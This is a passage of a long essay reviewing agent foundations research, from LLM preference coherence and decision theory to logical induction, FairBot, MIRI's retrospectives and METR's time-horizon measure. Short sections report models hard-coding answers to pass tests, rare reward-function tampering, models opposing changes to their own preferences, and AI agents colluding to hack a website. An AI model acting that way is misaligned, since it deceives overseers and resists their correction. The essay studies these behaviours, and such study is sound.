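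Gillen's argument is better than the coherence argument in one way. Gillen starts from the ability to overcome new obstacles, which companies want, and asks what that ability requires. This gives theorists a reason to study planning and goals in general, but less support for assuming that an agent has one permanent utility function, as most of the classic theorems do.

### Do language models have coherent preferences?

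Mazeika and colleagues tested how closely language models resemble the agents of the theory. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They then asked 18 open models and five proprietary ones which event they preferred in each of many pairs. They repeated the questions and reversed the order of the options, because a model may answer differently each time.

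They then looked for utilities that would reproduce the answers. In their model each outcome has an average utility μ and a variance σ², and the probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If x and y have averages of 2 and 1 and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time. The better the fitted numbers predict a model's choices, the more its answers resemble those of an agent with a utility function.

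The fit improved with scale. Larger models also had more definite preferences and fewer circular ones. In the largest, fewer than 1% of randomly chosen triples formed the kind of circle that makes a money pump possible. Coin-flip answers would give 25%, because two of the eight ways to settle three comparisons are circular. Larger models also valued gambles closer to the average value of their outcomes, even when the models had to work out the probabilities themselves, as with the winner of an election.

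The researchers ran two further tests for signs of planning and choice. The first used 20 small scenarios in which one state could lead to another with stated probabilities. The larger the model, the more it valued the earlier state according to where that state was likely to lead. This effect vanished when the researchers made the probabilities unrealistic. In the second test, models answered open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire. The largest models chose the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

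This is evidence against the idea that a trained network is too messy for the theory to describe. The models became coherent although nobody programmed them to be, and more capable models were more coherent, as defenders of idealised agents would predict. The researchers could also use a simple formula to estimate a model's utilities from its internal activity, and the estimates were more accurate for larger models. This shows that the network contains information about its utilities, but not that it uses that information to make decisions.

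However, the tests measure much less than the theory requires of an agent. A program that always picks whichever option comes first in the alphabet has perfectly transitive preferences and no goals. Models could likewise rank events by how pleasant the descriptions sound, or by how people usually rank them, and a utility function would fit either ranking well. Because the tests average over both orders of the options, the answers of a model that simply chose whichever was listed first would cancel out and look like indifference. An ideal agent would pick its favourite outcome every time, so a score a little above 60% means the utilities don't explain many of the choices.

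Other results fit imitation of human beings better than idealised rationality. The researchers asked models to choose between $1,000 now and a different sum up to five years later. After excluding models without a consistent pattern, they found that larger models came closer to hyperbolic discounting, in which the value of a reward falls quickly at first and then more slowly as the delay grows. People also tend to discount in this way, and it makes them change their minds. Someone who divides the value of a sum by one plus the delay in years prefers $100 now to $150 in a year, since 150/2 is 75. But they prefer $150 in six years to $100 in five, because 150/7 is about 21 and 100/6 is about 17. If they were due the $100 in five years, a trader could charge them to swap it for the later $150, then charge them again five years on to swap back. So the more capable models had fewer circular preferences,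 but their choices over time came closer to a pattern that exposes people to a money pump.

The findings on power were also mixed. Larger models valued gaining power by coercion less, while the value they placed on other kinds of power showed no trend with scale. Larger models were also more opposed to future changes in their own preferences, as theorists had long expected of agents that pursue goals. The researchers cautioned that this does not show that present models resist such changes. In all these experiments, the models answered questions about imagined events and had nothing at stake.

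A model's stated values can also conflict with its choices. According to the fitted utilities, OpenAI's GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, but the researchers note that it may deny this preference when asked directly. An agent with one utility function would give the same answer both times. A language model may instead have one set of habits for comparing scenarios and another for discussing equality, which is closer to Turner's picture of goals that depend on the situation.

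### Copies, predictors and decision theory

Preferences are only half of the theory, because an agent also has to work out what its choices imply. In Newcomb's problem, an accurate predictor has filled two boxes. One is transparent and contains $1,000. The other is closed, and contains $1 million only if the predictor expected the player to take the closed box alone. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time. A player who takes only the closed box can expect

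0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000

while one who takes both can expect

0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000

Causal decision theory still recommends taking both boxes, since the money is already in place and taking both adds $1,000. Evidential decision theory judges an action by what it would be evidence of, and recommends taking only the closed box. The program that plays the prisoner's dilemma against its own copy faces a similar choice. Such situations are ordinary for a language model, because a company can run thousands of copies of it at once and anybody with access can test in advance how it will respond.

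In 2024 Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues published a set of questions about problems of this type and put them to models from several companies. Some questions had answers that all decision theorists accept, while others asked for the model's opinion on points that theorists dispute. The models' opinions differed considerably, but models that did better on the questions with agreed answers tended to favour evidential reasoning.

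It is unclear how well this result predicts what models would do. A model has been trained on philosophers' arguments about Newcomb's problem, and it can recommend taking only the closed box in an essay without reasoning that way when it bargains with its own copy. Still, the result makes decision theory, one of the oldest topics in agent foundations, look less remote from practice. If copies of a model have to cooperate or compete, their developers will want to know which decision theory the copies actually follow. This problem remains under deep learning, and it can now arise in ordinary use because models are easy to copy.

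### Do the agents of 2026 come closer to the theory?

In 2026, AI companies also run language models as agents that work on a task for hours. Software around the model gives it a task in words, lets it use tools such as a browser or a code editor, saves its notes, and calls it again after every step. This system has more of the parts the theory assumes than a chatbot does. The task resembles a goal, the notes record something like beliefs, and the model plans and revises its plans. Developers can also train the model on whether it completed a long task. This rewards it for getting past obstacles, which is the ability Gillen's argument depends on.

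The resemblance to an ideal agent may still be shallow. Each task brings a new goal, so an agent could work persistently for a whole day without having any aim that lasts until the next. Its notes may be incomplete or wrong about what the network is responding to. And a system can score well on long tasks by learning many useful routines, without comparing outcomes on a single scale.

Cheating in programming tasks shows how hard it is to tell these possibilities apart. Models sometimes write the expected answers into their code so that it passes the tests without solving the problem. An ideal agent with the goal of passing the tests would do the same, but so would a network whose training had strengthened a habit of taking shortcuts. Turner distinguishes such cheating from attempts to control the reward itself, which he regards as rare. He counts eight cases in about 33,000 trials of an Anthropic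 experiment that gradually encouraged a model towards changing its own reward function. Even a model that writes about wanting a higher reward may be using the word loosely, repeating a stereotype about AI, or treating reward as a means to something else.

More informative experiments would follow the same agent through many unrelated tasks. If it kept protecting one outcome even when that made it do the tasks worse, a model with a lasting utility function would begin to seem appropriate. Shard theory would describe the agent better if its priorities changed whenever its instructions did. Researchers could also offer it a series of trades over a long job and check whether it ever pays to end up with what it had at the start.

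Turner says that to prove his prediction wrong, someone would have to show a system that chooses reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward, more than 70% of the time and in many different settings. The system would have to interfere with the reward signal itself, without having been deliberately trained to do so. Gillen's prediction is harder to test. He expects the pressure towards a single goal to dominate eventually but does not know when, so agents that still change goals with every task in 2026 would not refute him.

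## What had a decade of work produced, and was it too little?

Between 2013 and 2024, agent foundations researchers published a modest number of definitions and theorems, but no method for making a trained neural network safe. Their two best-known results are logical induction, a theory of how to be uncertain about mathematics, and Löbian cooperation, a proof that certain programs can rely on one another. The other main results are:

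- Probabilistic truth: no consistent theory of arithmetic can define which of its own statements are true, but Paul Christiano and colleagues proved in 2013 that a theory can describe how probable they are, if it tolerates an arbitrarily small error.
- Reflective oracles: in 2015 Benja Fallenstein and colleagues described an imaginary device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the device, and showed that it would let idealised agents such as AIXI model one another as equals.
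- Functional decision theory: Yudkowsky and Soares argued in 2017 that an agent should choose as if it were setting the output of its algorithm everywhere the algorithm runs, so it cooperates with its own copy and takes only the closed box in Newcomb's problem.
- Cartesian frames: Garrabrant's tables of 2020 have a row for each thing an agent could do, a column for each thing its environment could do and the resulting world in each cell, so theorists can compare different ways of separating the two.
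- Infra-Bayesianism: in the theory that Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, a reasoner with no exact hypothesis it can trust keeps a whole set of probability distributions and picks the action with the best guaranteed average result across the set.
- Finite factored sets: in 2021 Garrabrant showed how to describe possible worlds as combinations of independent factors and, from patterns in statistical data, infer which of two variables comes first.

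Functional decision theory has no general account of what would follow if a deterministic algorithm gave an output that it can't in fact give, a problem that Soares and Fallenstein described in 2014.

### Logical induction

In probability theory, if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. In logic, a true mathematical statement follows from any statement, including 1 + 1 = 2. So if the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, a perfect reasoner must be as sure of that as of 1 + 1 = 2, without doing any calculation. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) sought a theory for reasoners who have to work out such facts.

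"Logical Induction" treats the reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. Each mathematical statement has a share worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. A probability of 50% means the reasoner will buy or sell the share for 50 cents. The reasoner posts new prices every day while a slow process proves theorems one after another, and good prices should reflect what will be proved before the proofs arrive.

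A trader can make money from bad prices. Suppose nobody has had time to compute a program's output, and the market charges 70 cents for "the output is 0" and 60 cents for "the output is 1". A trader who sells one share of each collects $1.30. At most one of the statements is true, so the trader owes at most $1 and gains at least 30 cents. If the market makes the same mistake for every input to the program, the profit grows without limit.

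Traders can also exploit statistical patterns. Suppose the market always charges 30 cents for "the nth digit of π is a 7", however large n gets. As far as anybody can tell without computing them, about a tenth of the digits are 7s. A trader who sells a share for each digit therefore gains on average

0.30 − 0.10 × 1.00 = 0.20

per share, or about $200 over a thousand digits. To stop this, the market has to bring its price down towards 10 cents.

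A trader exploits the market if its possible gains are unlimited while its possible losses stay below some fixed limit. The logical induction criterion is that no efficient trader can do this. A trader is efficient if the time needed to work out its trades for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. Without this restriction, the criterion would be impossible to meet, because a trader with unlimited computing power would work out the answers and bet on them. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter presentation of the theory, states the main theorem that for any process supplying the proofs, some computable sequence of prices meets the criterion.

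The proof includes an algorithm. On day n it takes the first n trading strategies from a list that covers all the efficient ones, caps the losses of each and pools their orders. The strategies must respond to prices without sudden jumps, so a fixed-point theorem guarantees that at some set of prices the pool can gain almost nothing, whichever statements turn out to be true. The algorithm searches for such prices and posts them.

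Requiring traders to respond smoothly to prices also deals with a paradox. Consider the statement "today's price for this statement is below 50 cents". If the price is 40 cents, the statement is true and a share is worth $1. If the price is 60 cents, the statement is false and a share is worth nothing. Every exact price therefore looks wrong, but smooth traders can't switch abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents, so the price settles closer and closer to 50 cents.

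Logical induction largely answers, as mathematics, one of the questions on MIRI's original agenda. Demski and Garrabrant had described reasoners whose beliefs keep swinging back and forth as proofs arrive. A logical inductor's beliefs settle, and in the limit they are consistent. Long before that, it learns many patterns faster than the proofs appear. It also learns to trust its future beliefs more than its present ones. This is part of what an agent needs to trust a later version of itself, but the theorem does not cover whether the later version will have the same goals.

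Garrabrant and his co-authors called their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It wastes computing power and can't choose which questions to work on, and its guarantees hold only in the limit or after an extremely long time. The delay arises partly because the market adds only one trader a day from a list of strategies. A strategy that takes 200 bits to write down, about 25 characters of text, could be anywhere in the first 10^60 or so entries. Until the market reaches that strategy, it can keep making the mistake that the strategy would exploit.

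Soares and Fallenstein had hoped for something like Claude Shannon's ideal chess player, and logical induction fits that description well. But Shannon's 1950 paper also explained how a real machine could approximate the ideal, by looking a few moves ahead and scoring the resulting positions. Garrabrant and colleagues offered no comparable way to approximate logical induction.

It is also impossible to tell from any finite set of answers whether a language model meets the criterion, because one of the theorems shows that changing the prices on any finite number of days makes no difference to whether a reasoner meets it. To test a model, researchers would need a numerical version, such as a limit on how much a particular set of simple traders could win over 10,000 questions. They could then ask the model for its probabilities and let the traders bet against it. This could be a useful measure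 of how consistent the model's mathematical beliefs are, but a model with perfectly consistent beliefs might still have dangerous goals.

### Löbian cooperation

In the 1980s, economists began to study a prisoner's dilemma between programs that can read each other's source code before they move. One solution is a program that cooperates only if its opponent's code is identical to its own. Two copies of this program cooperate, and no opponent can exploit it. But it defects against a program that differs from it only in formatting. A program could instead run its opponent to see what it does, but if both programs try this, neither ever finishes running.

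*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) describes FairBot, a program that looks for a proof, from the standard axioms of arithmetic, that its opponent will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if such a proof exists and defects otherwise. As long as the axioms prove only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it.

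It isn't obvious what two FairBots do when they meet. Each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, so both cooperating and both defecting seem possible. Suppose two programmers have written them separately. Let A be the statement that the first one cooperates, and B the statement that the second one does. As before, □ means "it is provable that", and ∧ means "and". By the way the programs work,

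□A → B

□B → A

A proof that both cooperate would contain a proof of each half:

□(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B)

Putting these lines together gives

□(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B)

So if there is a proof that both cooperate, both do cooperate. This implication is provable from the axioms of arithmetic, as Löb's theorem requires. By the theorem, it is then provable that both cooperate. Each FairBot finds the proof it needs and cooperates. In the five-and-ten problem, the same theorem led a program to take the smaller banknote.

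The outcome depends on which action requires a proof. A program that cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect sounds friendlier than FairBot. But two such programs defect against each other, because every line of the derivation still holds if A and B now mean that the two programs defect. Intuition is a poor guide to self-referential agents, which is a good reason to prove theorems about them.

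FairBot's one weakness is that it cooperates with programs that always cooperate, even though it could safely exploit them. Barasz and his co-authors therefore designed PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot but exploits programs that always cooperate. Its extra check needs axioms slightly stronger than those of arithmetic. Proving that FairBot defects against a program that always defects requires showing that arithmetic can't prove that program will cooperate. This means assuming that arithmetic is consistent, which by Gödel's theorem arithmetic can't prove about itself.

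Soares and Fallenstein had asked what a program should do if its opponent runs the same algorithm in another programming language. FairBot handles this case well, since it cooperates even with versions of itself that use certain other axioms. But the theory doesn't identify a best program, and Barasz and colleagues found several obstacles to any useful definition of "best" among programs of this kind.

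The original FairBot can also search for ever. Andrew Critch dealt with this in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016), where FairBot gives up after checking all proofs up to length k. If k is tiny, two copies of this FairBot can't complete a proof and both defect. Critch proved that they cooperate once k is large enough, although one might expect them to search in vain up to any limit.

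How large k must be is still an open problem. In *Math for AI Safety*, which invites mathematicians to work in the field, Levine (2026) asks for a bound with explicit constants, which would turn "a possibility theorem into a budget". A table of the smallest k that works for a few simple programs would be a start. The result itself is secure, since Levine reports that Duclaux and colleagues have formalised this kind of reasoning in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. Other researchers still use the result. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) derives FairBot's cooperation again in an appendix.

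A language model is very different from FairBot. It consists of billions of numbers, too many for another model to read as input, and people don't know how to write short proofs about what it will do. Each side would also have to be sure that the code it inspected was the code the other would run. A more realistic plan is to let a short program control the final move, with the language model only advising it. The theorem could then apply to the short program, but not to the language model.

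Simulation may be easier than proof for trained models. In one scheme that Levine describes, a program usually runs its opponent and responds to the result, but with some small probability it acts without running the opponent, so the chain of simulations ends. If that probability is 5%, the chain is 20 levels deep on average. A company could afford to run a model 20 times, but nobody knows how to produce the proofs.

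It is also unclear whether better cooperation between AI systems would make people safer. Levine warns that agents that can read each other's code might collude against the people they work for. In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents set out to hack the website Hugging Face, a goal given to them by another agent rather than a person. They cooperated without FairBot's proofs, and people would have been better off if they had failed to cooperate.

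### Theorems that start from behaviour

Some newer results need no assumptions about how an agent works inside. Levine explains a theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt about agents that continue to do well when somebody changes their environment. Suppose an agent has to choose between two treatments. The first works only if a hidden variable is 0, and cures a fraction a of patients in that case. The second works only if the variable is 1, and then cures a fraction b. An experimenter sets the variable to 1 with probability α and tells the agent the value of α. The agent should switch treatments when

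(1 − α) × a = α × b

If the agent switches at α = 0.6, then a/b = 1.5, so it is acting as if the first treatment were 1.5 times as effective as the second. By repeating this test, the experimenter can recover the causal model that the agent's choices imply. Richens and Everitt proved that this works for almost all problems of a certain type, with an error that shrinks to zero as the agent's choices approach optimal.

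In a follow-up with David Abel, they considered agents that pursue goals with many steps. The error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of steps, so a hundred times as many steps cuts it to a tenth. This holds even for agents that usually fail.

Theorems of this kind are much easier to apply to trained models than logical induction is, because an experimenter needs to observe only the agent's choices. But the first theorem assumes that the experimenter already knows what the agent wants, and that the agent's decision doesn't affect the variables that determine its score. It also doesn't show that the network stores anything like the causal model. For alignment, people most need to know the agent's goals, but if these are unknown as well as its beliefs, behaviour alone can't determine both, because many combinations of beliefs and goals lead to the same choices.

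### What people in the field concluded

In its January 2024 strategy update, MIRI wrote that alignment research, including its own, had made little progress compared with what was required. It thought that most of the field was working on questions unrelated to the main difficulties, or assuming those difficulties away. MIRI was judging progress by whether people could align AI systems smarter than themselves. Excellent mathematics could still fall far short of that standard, so the statement does not judge the quality of the theorems. MIRI's assessment also covers the secret research that Soares had already called a failure in 2020.

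A theorist whom MIRI used to pay gave a different assessment in a comment on researcher John Wentworth's postmortem of the alignment field. The theorist thought MIRI had made important progress in agent foundations but had missed an opportunity to do much more, and blamed an echo chamber, too much deference to the founders' ideas, poor organisation, and hubris that led MIRI to give too little attention to earlier research. The theorist added that when MIRI in effect declared defeat, many people concluded that every approach of this type was doomed.

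The theorist is recruiting for a separate mathematical programme, and so has an interest in saying that MIRI failed for reasons peculiar to MIRI. But the theorist hesitated to criticise MIRI while on its payroll, and felt uneasy doing so even afterwards. The charge that MIRI ignored earlier research fits its two best-known papers badly. The FairBot paper builds openly on the work of the 1980s economists, and the logical induction paper traces its requirements for good reasoning to work by I. J. Good, Haim Gaifman and others from 1950 onwards. The charge of isolation is more convincing, because MIRI kept much of its later research secret.

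The argument resumed in 2026 with Richard Ngo's post *What just happened? A retrospective of AI alignment* (also discussed in *Did the alignment community underestimate its power?*). Ngo, who had told Turner that thinking about optimal policies was a mistake, dismissed agent foundations for his first five years in AI safety but took it up about two years before writing the post. He calls it the only part of alignment research that consistently aims at deep scientific progress. He cites a logic professor who thought the 2013 result on probabilistic truth belonged in every logic textbook. He also sees deep insights in the work on decision theory and Löbian cooperation, but concedes that nobody has yet built on them in a way that makes their depth obvious.

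One reader asked why Ngo thought so highly of this work. The reader argued that intelligence might be too complicated for theories like those of physics. Any theory would then have to rest on absurd simplifications, and studying human intelligence would be more relevant. Ngo replied that people could have said the same about motion before Newton or about life before Darwin. Before anyone understands a subject, it is hard to tell whether it is hopelessly messy. He granted that some subjects stay messy, so his reply supports looking for a theory of agents without giving any reason to think one exists.

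Vladimir Slepnev, whom Barasz and his co-authors credit with first proving that two FairBots cooperate, saw little connection between agent foundations and the AI systems that companies are now building. To him it was "only" an extremely enjoyable field of mathematics and philosophy, and he left it to others to decide whether it deserved money or prestige. His doubts about its use are more credible because he loves the subject and, not being one of those who left after 2022, has no change of career to justify.

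Other readers disagreed about what counts as agent foundations. One thought that other lines of research were fruitful too, including work on multi-agent games and the use of causal diagrams to define an agent, though none was ready for use in real systems. Ngo answered that he would count those two as agent foundations. Another reader argued that the ideas of deception and inner misalignment came more from theorists than from experimenters. Counting all of this, along with theorems such as Richens and Everitt's, makes the programme look considerably more productive. But the broader count doesn't help someone deciding whether to join a team like MIRI's, because much of the extra work came from people elsewhere who used different methods.

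Ngo answers doubts like Slepnev's in the second post of his series, also called *What just happened?*. He hopes that a better understanding of intelligence will help people align neural networks that companies have built without it. He also concedes that companies have come much closer to AGI without learning anything fundamentally new about intelligence. That removes one old argument for theory, that nobody could build AGI without it, but leaves open whether anybody can align AGI without it.

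### How much do ten or twenty people prove?

The reader of MIRI's strategy update who counted only ten to twenty original thinkers in alignment thought that their lack of success says little about whether the problem is solvable. A rough calculation supports this. Twenty people working for ten years would amount to 200 person-years, and ten people to 100, so take 150. Compare two possibilities: in one, each person-year has a 1 in 100 chance of producing the crucial breakthrough, and in the other the chance is 1 in 1,000. The probability of seeing no breakthrough is

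0.99^150 ≈ 0.22

in the easier case and

0.999^150 ≈ 0.86

in the harder one. A decade of failure therefore favours the harder case by about four to one. That is real evidence, but far from proof. If the researchers had so much in common that their 150 years were worth only 30 independent ones, the figures become 0.74 and 0.97, and failure favours the harder case by only 1.3 to one.

The same numbers are much less reassuring to anyone who expects advanced AI soon. In the harder case, twenty people would need about 50 years on average to find the breakthrough. The argument from small numbers counters the claim that the problem is impossible, but it does little to counter MIRI's stated reason for closing the team, which was that results would come too late. More people would shorten the wait, but little of the money for AI safety went to this work. According to Ngo, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy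 gave MIRI $3.75 million in 2017, less than a tenth of what it spent on AI safety that year, and gave OpenAI $30 million.

### A fair standard

By academic standards, the output looks respectable for such a small group. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) records that a version of the FairBot paper appeared at a workshop of a major AI conference in 2014, and that the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* published Critch's work on bounded proofs in 2019. Twelve years after the workshop, Levine chose FairBot as the opening example for mathematicians. But MIRI didn't ask for money to do pure mathematics, and most of the people who left had come because they were worried about AI.

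Asking whether the theorists had solved alignment would also be unfair. *How hard a problem is alignment?* compares the effort put into AI safety with the effort behind great engineering projects. It concludes that the problem is harder than the steam engine but probably easier than the Apollo programme, and guesses that the whole field is 10% to 20% of the way there. At its peak, Apollo employed about 400,000 people, who did about 200 person-years of work every hour, assuming a working year of 2,000 hours.

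A better comparison is with the theory that came before the engineering. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, a Russian schoolteacher, published an equation for the speed that a rocket gains by burning its fuel:

Δv = v × ln(m₀/m₁)

Here v is the speed of the exhaust, and m₀ and m₁ are the rocket's mass before and after the burn. With an exhaust speed of 3 kilometres per second, a rocket that is nine tenths fuel gains about 6.9 kilometres per second, which isn't enough to reach orbit. Nobody could build such a rocket at the time, and the equation ignores gravity and air. But engineers could use the equation, which one person had found, to work out what they would need with any fuel.

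A fair standard for a small group of theorists is roughly that their results hold for systems they never saw and give the builders of those systems a number or test they can use. Logical induction and Löbian cooperation meet only the first half of that standard. They apply to a very wide range of reasoners and programs, but logical induction has no useful bound on how long good beliefs take to arrive, and mathematicians are still trying to find out how long a proof FairBot needs. Richens and Everitt's theorem comes closer because it describes an experiment and bounds the experiment's error, but it recovers an agent's model of the world only when the agent's goals are already known.

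## Did visible progress and colleagues elsewhere draw people away?

Weak results can explain why a researcher stopped working on agent foundations, but not what they did next. Other kinds of safety work had attractions, including problems that a newcomer could finish and colleagues who had already finished some. A researcher could want these things and still think agent foundations was worth doing.

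In September 2023, in the dialogue that Bird Concept and colleagues published, Kwa said he wanted the feedback that his MIRI project had lacked, and problems that were tractable and "clean in a computer science way". He was most excited about interpretability and AI control, the study of how to use an AI system safely even if it may be working against its users. In both fields he saw "an explosion of really good work lately". He hoped to work his way up from there to ideas that were only mildly confused. One of these was mild optimisation, the problem of building a system that pursues a goal without pushing it to extremes, which MIRI had put on its 2016 agenda for learning systems.

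He also wanted different colleagues. He invited people to work with him if they had a doctorate in a field close to computer science, or two papers at leading machine learning conferences. Nobody on his team at MIRI had either. The team had enough money, since Soares remembered offering to pay for the project even while hesitating to mentor it, but an experienced researcher's time had been harder to get.

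Enjoyment mattered as well. When Jeremy Gillen questioned Kwa's complaint about the lack of concrete problems, Kwa gave three reasons why it bothered him, and the last was "It's less fun for me." Few people do good work for ten years on something they dislike. Gillen preferred the most confused problems, which he thought were the most valuable ones for him to work on, mostly because so few people were trying, so the burst of activity that attracted Kwa to interpretability would have been a reason for Gillen to stay out of it.

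Hubinger's wish to be near the newest language models and Turner's wish for a concrete impact were also attractions more than complaints.

### Money and prestige

Money is a plausible attraction, at least for the people who lost their posts. After MIRI closed its agent foundations team, a new group, the Agent Foundations Field Network, applied to the Survival and Flourishing Fund on behalf of several former MIRI researchers. Someone involved in the group said that it had received only fairly small amounts, and that individuals would probably keep applying for grants separately. Scarce funding is a reason to take a salaried job elsewhere, but it doesn't show that anyone took one for the money. Demski, who was looking for funding, wanted to continue the same research.

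Richard Ngo, who joined OpenAI in 2021, thinks incentives influenced the field in a less obvious way. In the second *What just happened?* post, he argues that people who choose research by its expected effect on the future can nearly always find a future where their favourite project helps. They then tend to favour projects that offer money, prestige or closeness to power.

One of Ngo's examples is WebGPT, an OpenAI project to let a language model browse the internet. As he remembers it, the argument for calling this alignment research was roughly that a model that could look things up would be more honest. That was enough to attract several researchers who cared about alignment. WebGPT then became the direct predecessor of ChatGPT, whose launch brought many billions of dollars into making AI more capable.

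Ngo also describes how a respected colleague can draw others in. Paul Christiano had helped prove the results on probabilistic truth and Löbian cooperation. He came to believe that companies might build AGI without learning anything fundamentally new about intelligence, and he went to OpenAI to work on aligning such systems. In Ngo's view, people treated Christiano's good predictions and general thoughtfulness as evidence that OpenAI's strategy was sound, although his reasons for the work differed from those of others at the company.

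Ngo saw some of this as an insider, and he criticises his own behaviour too. He found that he had once strongly downvoted a post criticising the AI companies, probably because he was afraid of alienating OpenAI. But he concedes that it is hard to know why any particular person accepted a particular argument. His account also concerns people who joined AI companies, whereas Kwa went to a nonprofit.

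### Searching under the streetlight

In a postmortem of the alignment field posted on LessWrong in December 2024, John Wentworth explained the drift without assuming that anybody wanted money or status. He compared most of the field to the drunk in the old joke who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because the light is better there. Wentworth, who works on theories of agency himself, thought these researchers were studying problems that were easy to make progress on instead of the ones that would decide whether people survive.

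He illustrates this with two imaginary newcomers. Alice spends a few months on the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows, even when its trainers can't check the answer. Bob spends his on debate, a proposal in which AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge. By the end Alice understands much better why her problem is hard, but she correctly sees that she doesn't know how to make progress on it, so she moves to technical governance. Bob has some small but real results, so he carries on, and over time the field fills up with people like him.

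A toy calculation shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose that 100 people start on a hard problem and 100 on an easy one, and that each year 20% of the first group and 80% of the second see enough progress to continue. After two years the numbers are

100 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 4

and

100 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 64

so 94% of the remaining researchers work on the easy problem. Nobody has changed their mind about which problem is more important. The hard problem also has fewer people left to teach the next newcomer, which makes it harder still.

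The second half of Wentworth's explanation is that people flinch from the hardest parts of alignment and then find reasons not to face them. His remedy was to recruit people with about the technical strength of a physics postdoc, who might make progress on the hard problems and so have less reason to avoid them. MIRI had looked for much the same kind of person.

The calculation can't show that people chose the wrong work. As Wentworth acknowledged, selection would fill the field with people doing easy things whether or not those were the right things to do. To call the result a mistake, he needs a separate argument that the harder problems people left are the ones that need solving, and his post mostly took that for granted. A reader who thinks, as Turner does, that much of the older case for AI risk was wrong will conclude that people left problems that didn't need solving.

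Theorists, too, can favor problems they can make progress on over problems that matter more. Mathematicians like problems that yield elegant theorems, and researchers in agent foundations used Löb's theorem to prove several. Programs that read each other's source code are a good subject for proofs, but that doesn't mean they are the main source of danger.

Kwa's case fits the first half of the explanation better than the second. Like Alice, he tried a hard problem, came to understand it better and left without solving it, but he didn't then persuade himself that it was unimportant. In the dialogue he called robustly pointing an agent at a goal an important problem, though perhaps not a tractable one, and recommended that people solve the parts they could. Someone who flinches would be more likely to say that the problem had gone away. Nobody knows how much he would have achieved in another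 few years, so it's unclear whether leaving was a mistake.

### What Kwa's new work produced

Kwa had asked for colleagues, and at METR he got them. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) has 26 authors, with Kwa and Ben West listed first and credited equally. Another is Lawrence Chan, who had told Kwa how an academic group in Berkeley got from confusion to ordinary computer science.

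Scores on AI tests are hard to interpret, and new models soon reach the top of each test, so researchers can't easily compare a model from 2019 with one from 2025. Kwa and his colleagues put all the models on one scale, based on how long a skilled person needs for the tasks each model can do.

The researchers used 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person a second or so, such as picking out which of four files is a script. One of the longer ones, making a program for testing financial trades run much faster, takes about eight hours. Skilled professionals made more than 800 timed attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. Only about half of the attempts at the longer tasks succeeded, and the researchers used only the successful ones to set a task's length. For 21 tasks, they estimated the time themselves.

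They then had each AI model try each task about eight times and fitted a curve to its successes and failures. If t is the time a person needs for a task, the curve is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability is one half, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. Take a model with a horizon of 60 minutes and a β of 0.86, a value chosen for illustration. It succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person an hour, 80% of the time on tasks of 12 minutes, and 20% of the time on tasks of five hours. The horizon is therefore a measure of difficulty. It is neither the time for which a model runs nor a length of task that it completes reliably.

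The horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2, from 2019, to about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, from 2025, a 3,300-fold increase. Across all the models, it doubled about every 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. Horizons at 80% reliability were four to six times shorter but grew at almost the same rate. If the trend continued, the horizon would pass one month of human work between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

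The trend gave Kwa the kind of feedback he had wanted, because every new model tested it and anyone could see whether the next point fell near the line. The AI agents did worst on the kind of work he had found so frustrating. When the researchers read through failed attempts, they noticed that the agents struggled when they had no clear feedback or had to look for information.

The graph became famous well outside AI safety. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, report that the *New York Times* compared it to Moore's law, the long-running trend in computer chips, and called METR "the world's informal A.I. umpire". They also say that it helped start the campaign to slow AI development, and name the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the US senator Bernie Sanders as participants. Nguyen and Fithian are statisticians and didn't test that claim,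 but if it is right, a former MIRI researcher probably did more for MIRI's new political aim with the graph than he would have with another year of theory.

Other researchers soon built on the measure. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) uses METR's data to examine whether an agent's chance of success falls exponentially as tasks get longer, as it would if the agent had a fixed chance of failing in each minute. In that case, its 80% horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon. The gap that Kwa and colleagues measured between the two horizons is somewhat larger.

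Critics have mostly questioned what the graph means for ordinary work. Kwa and his colleagues scored the longer tasks for "messiness", using 16 features that separate difficult real tasks from theirs, such as whether the situation changes while the agent is working. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half, which were the more realistic tasks. Kwa and his colleagues partly answer this with their finding that performance improved at a similar rate on both halves, so the messy tasks lower the line but don't reduce its slope. If the true horizons were a tenth of the measured ones, each milestone would arrive 3.3 doublings, or a little under two years, later.

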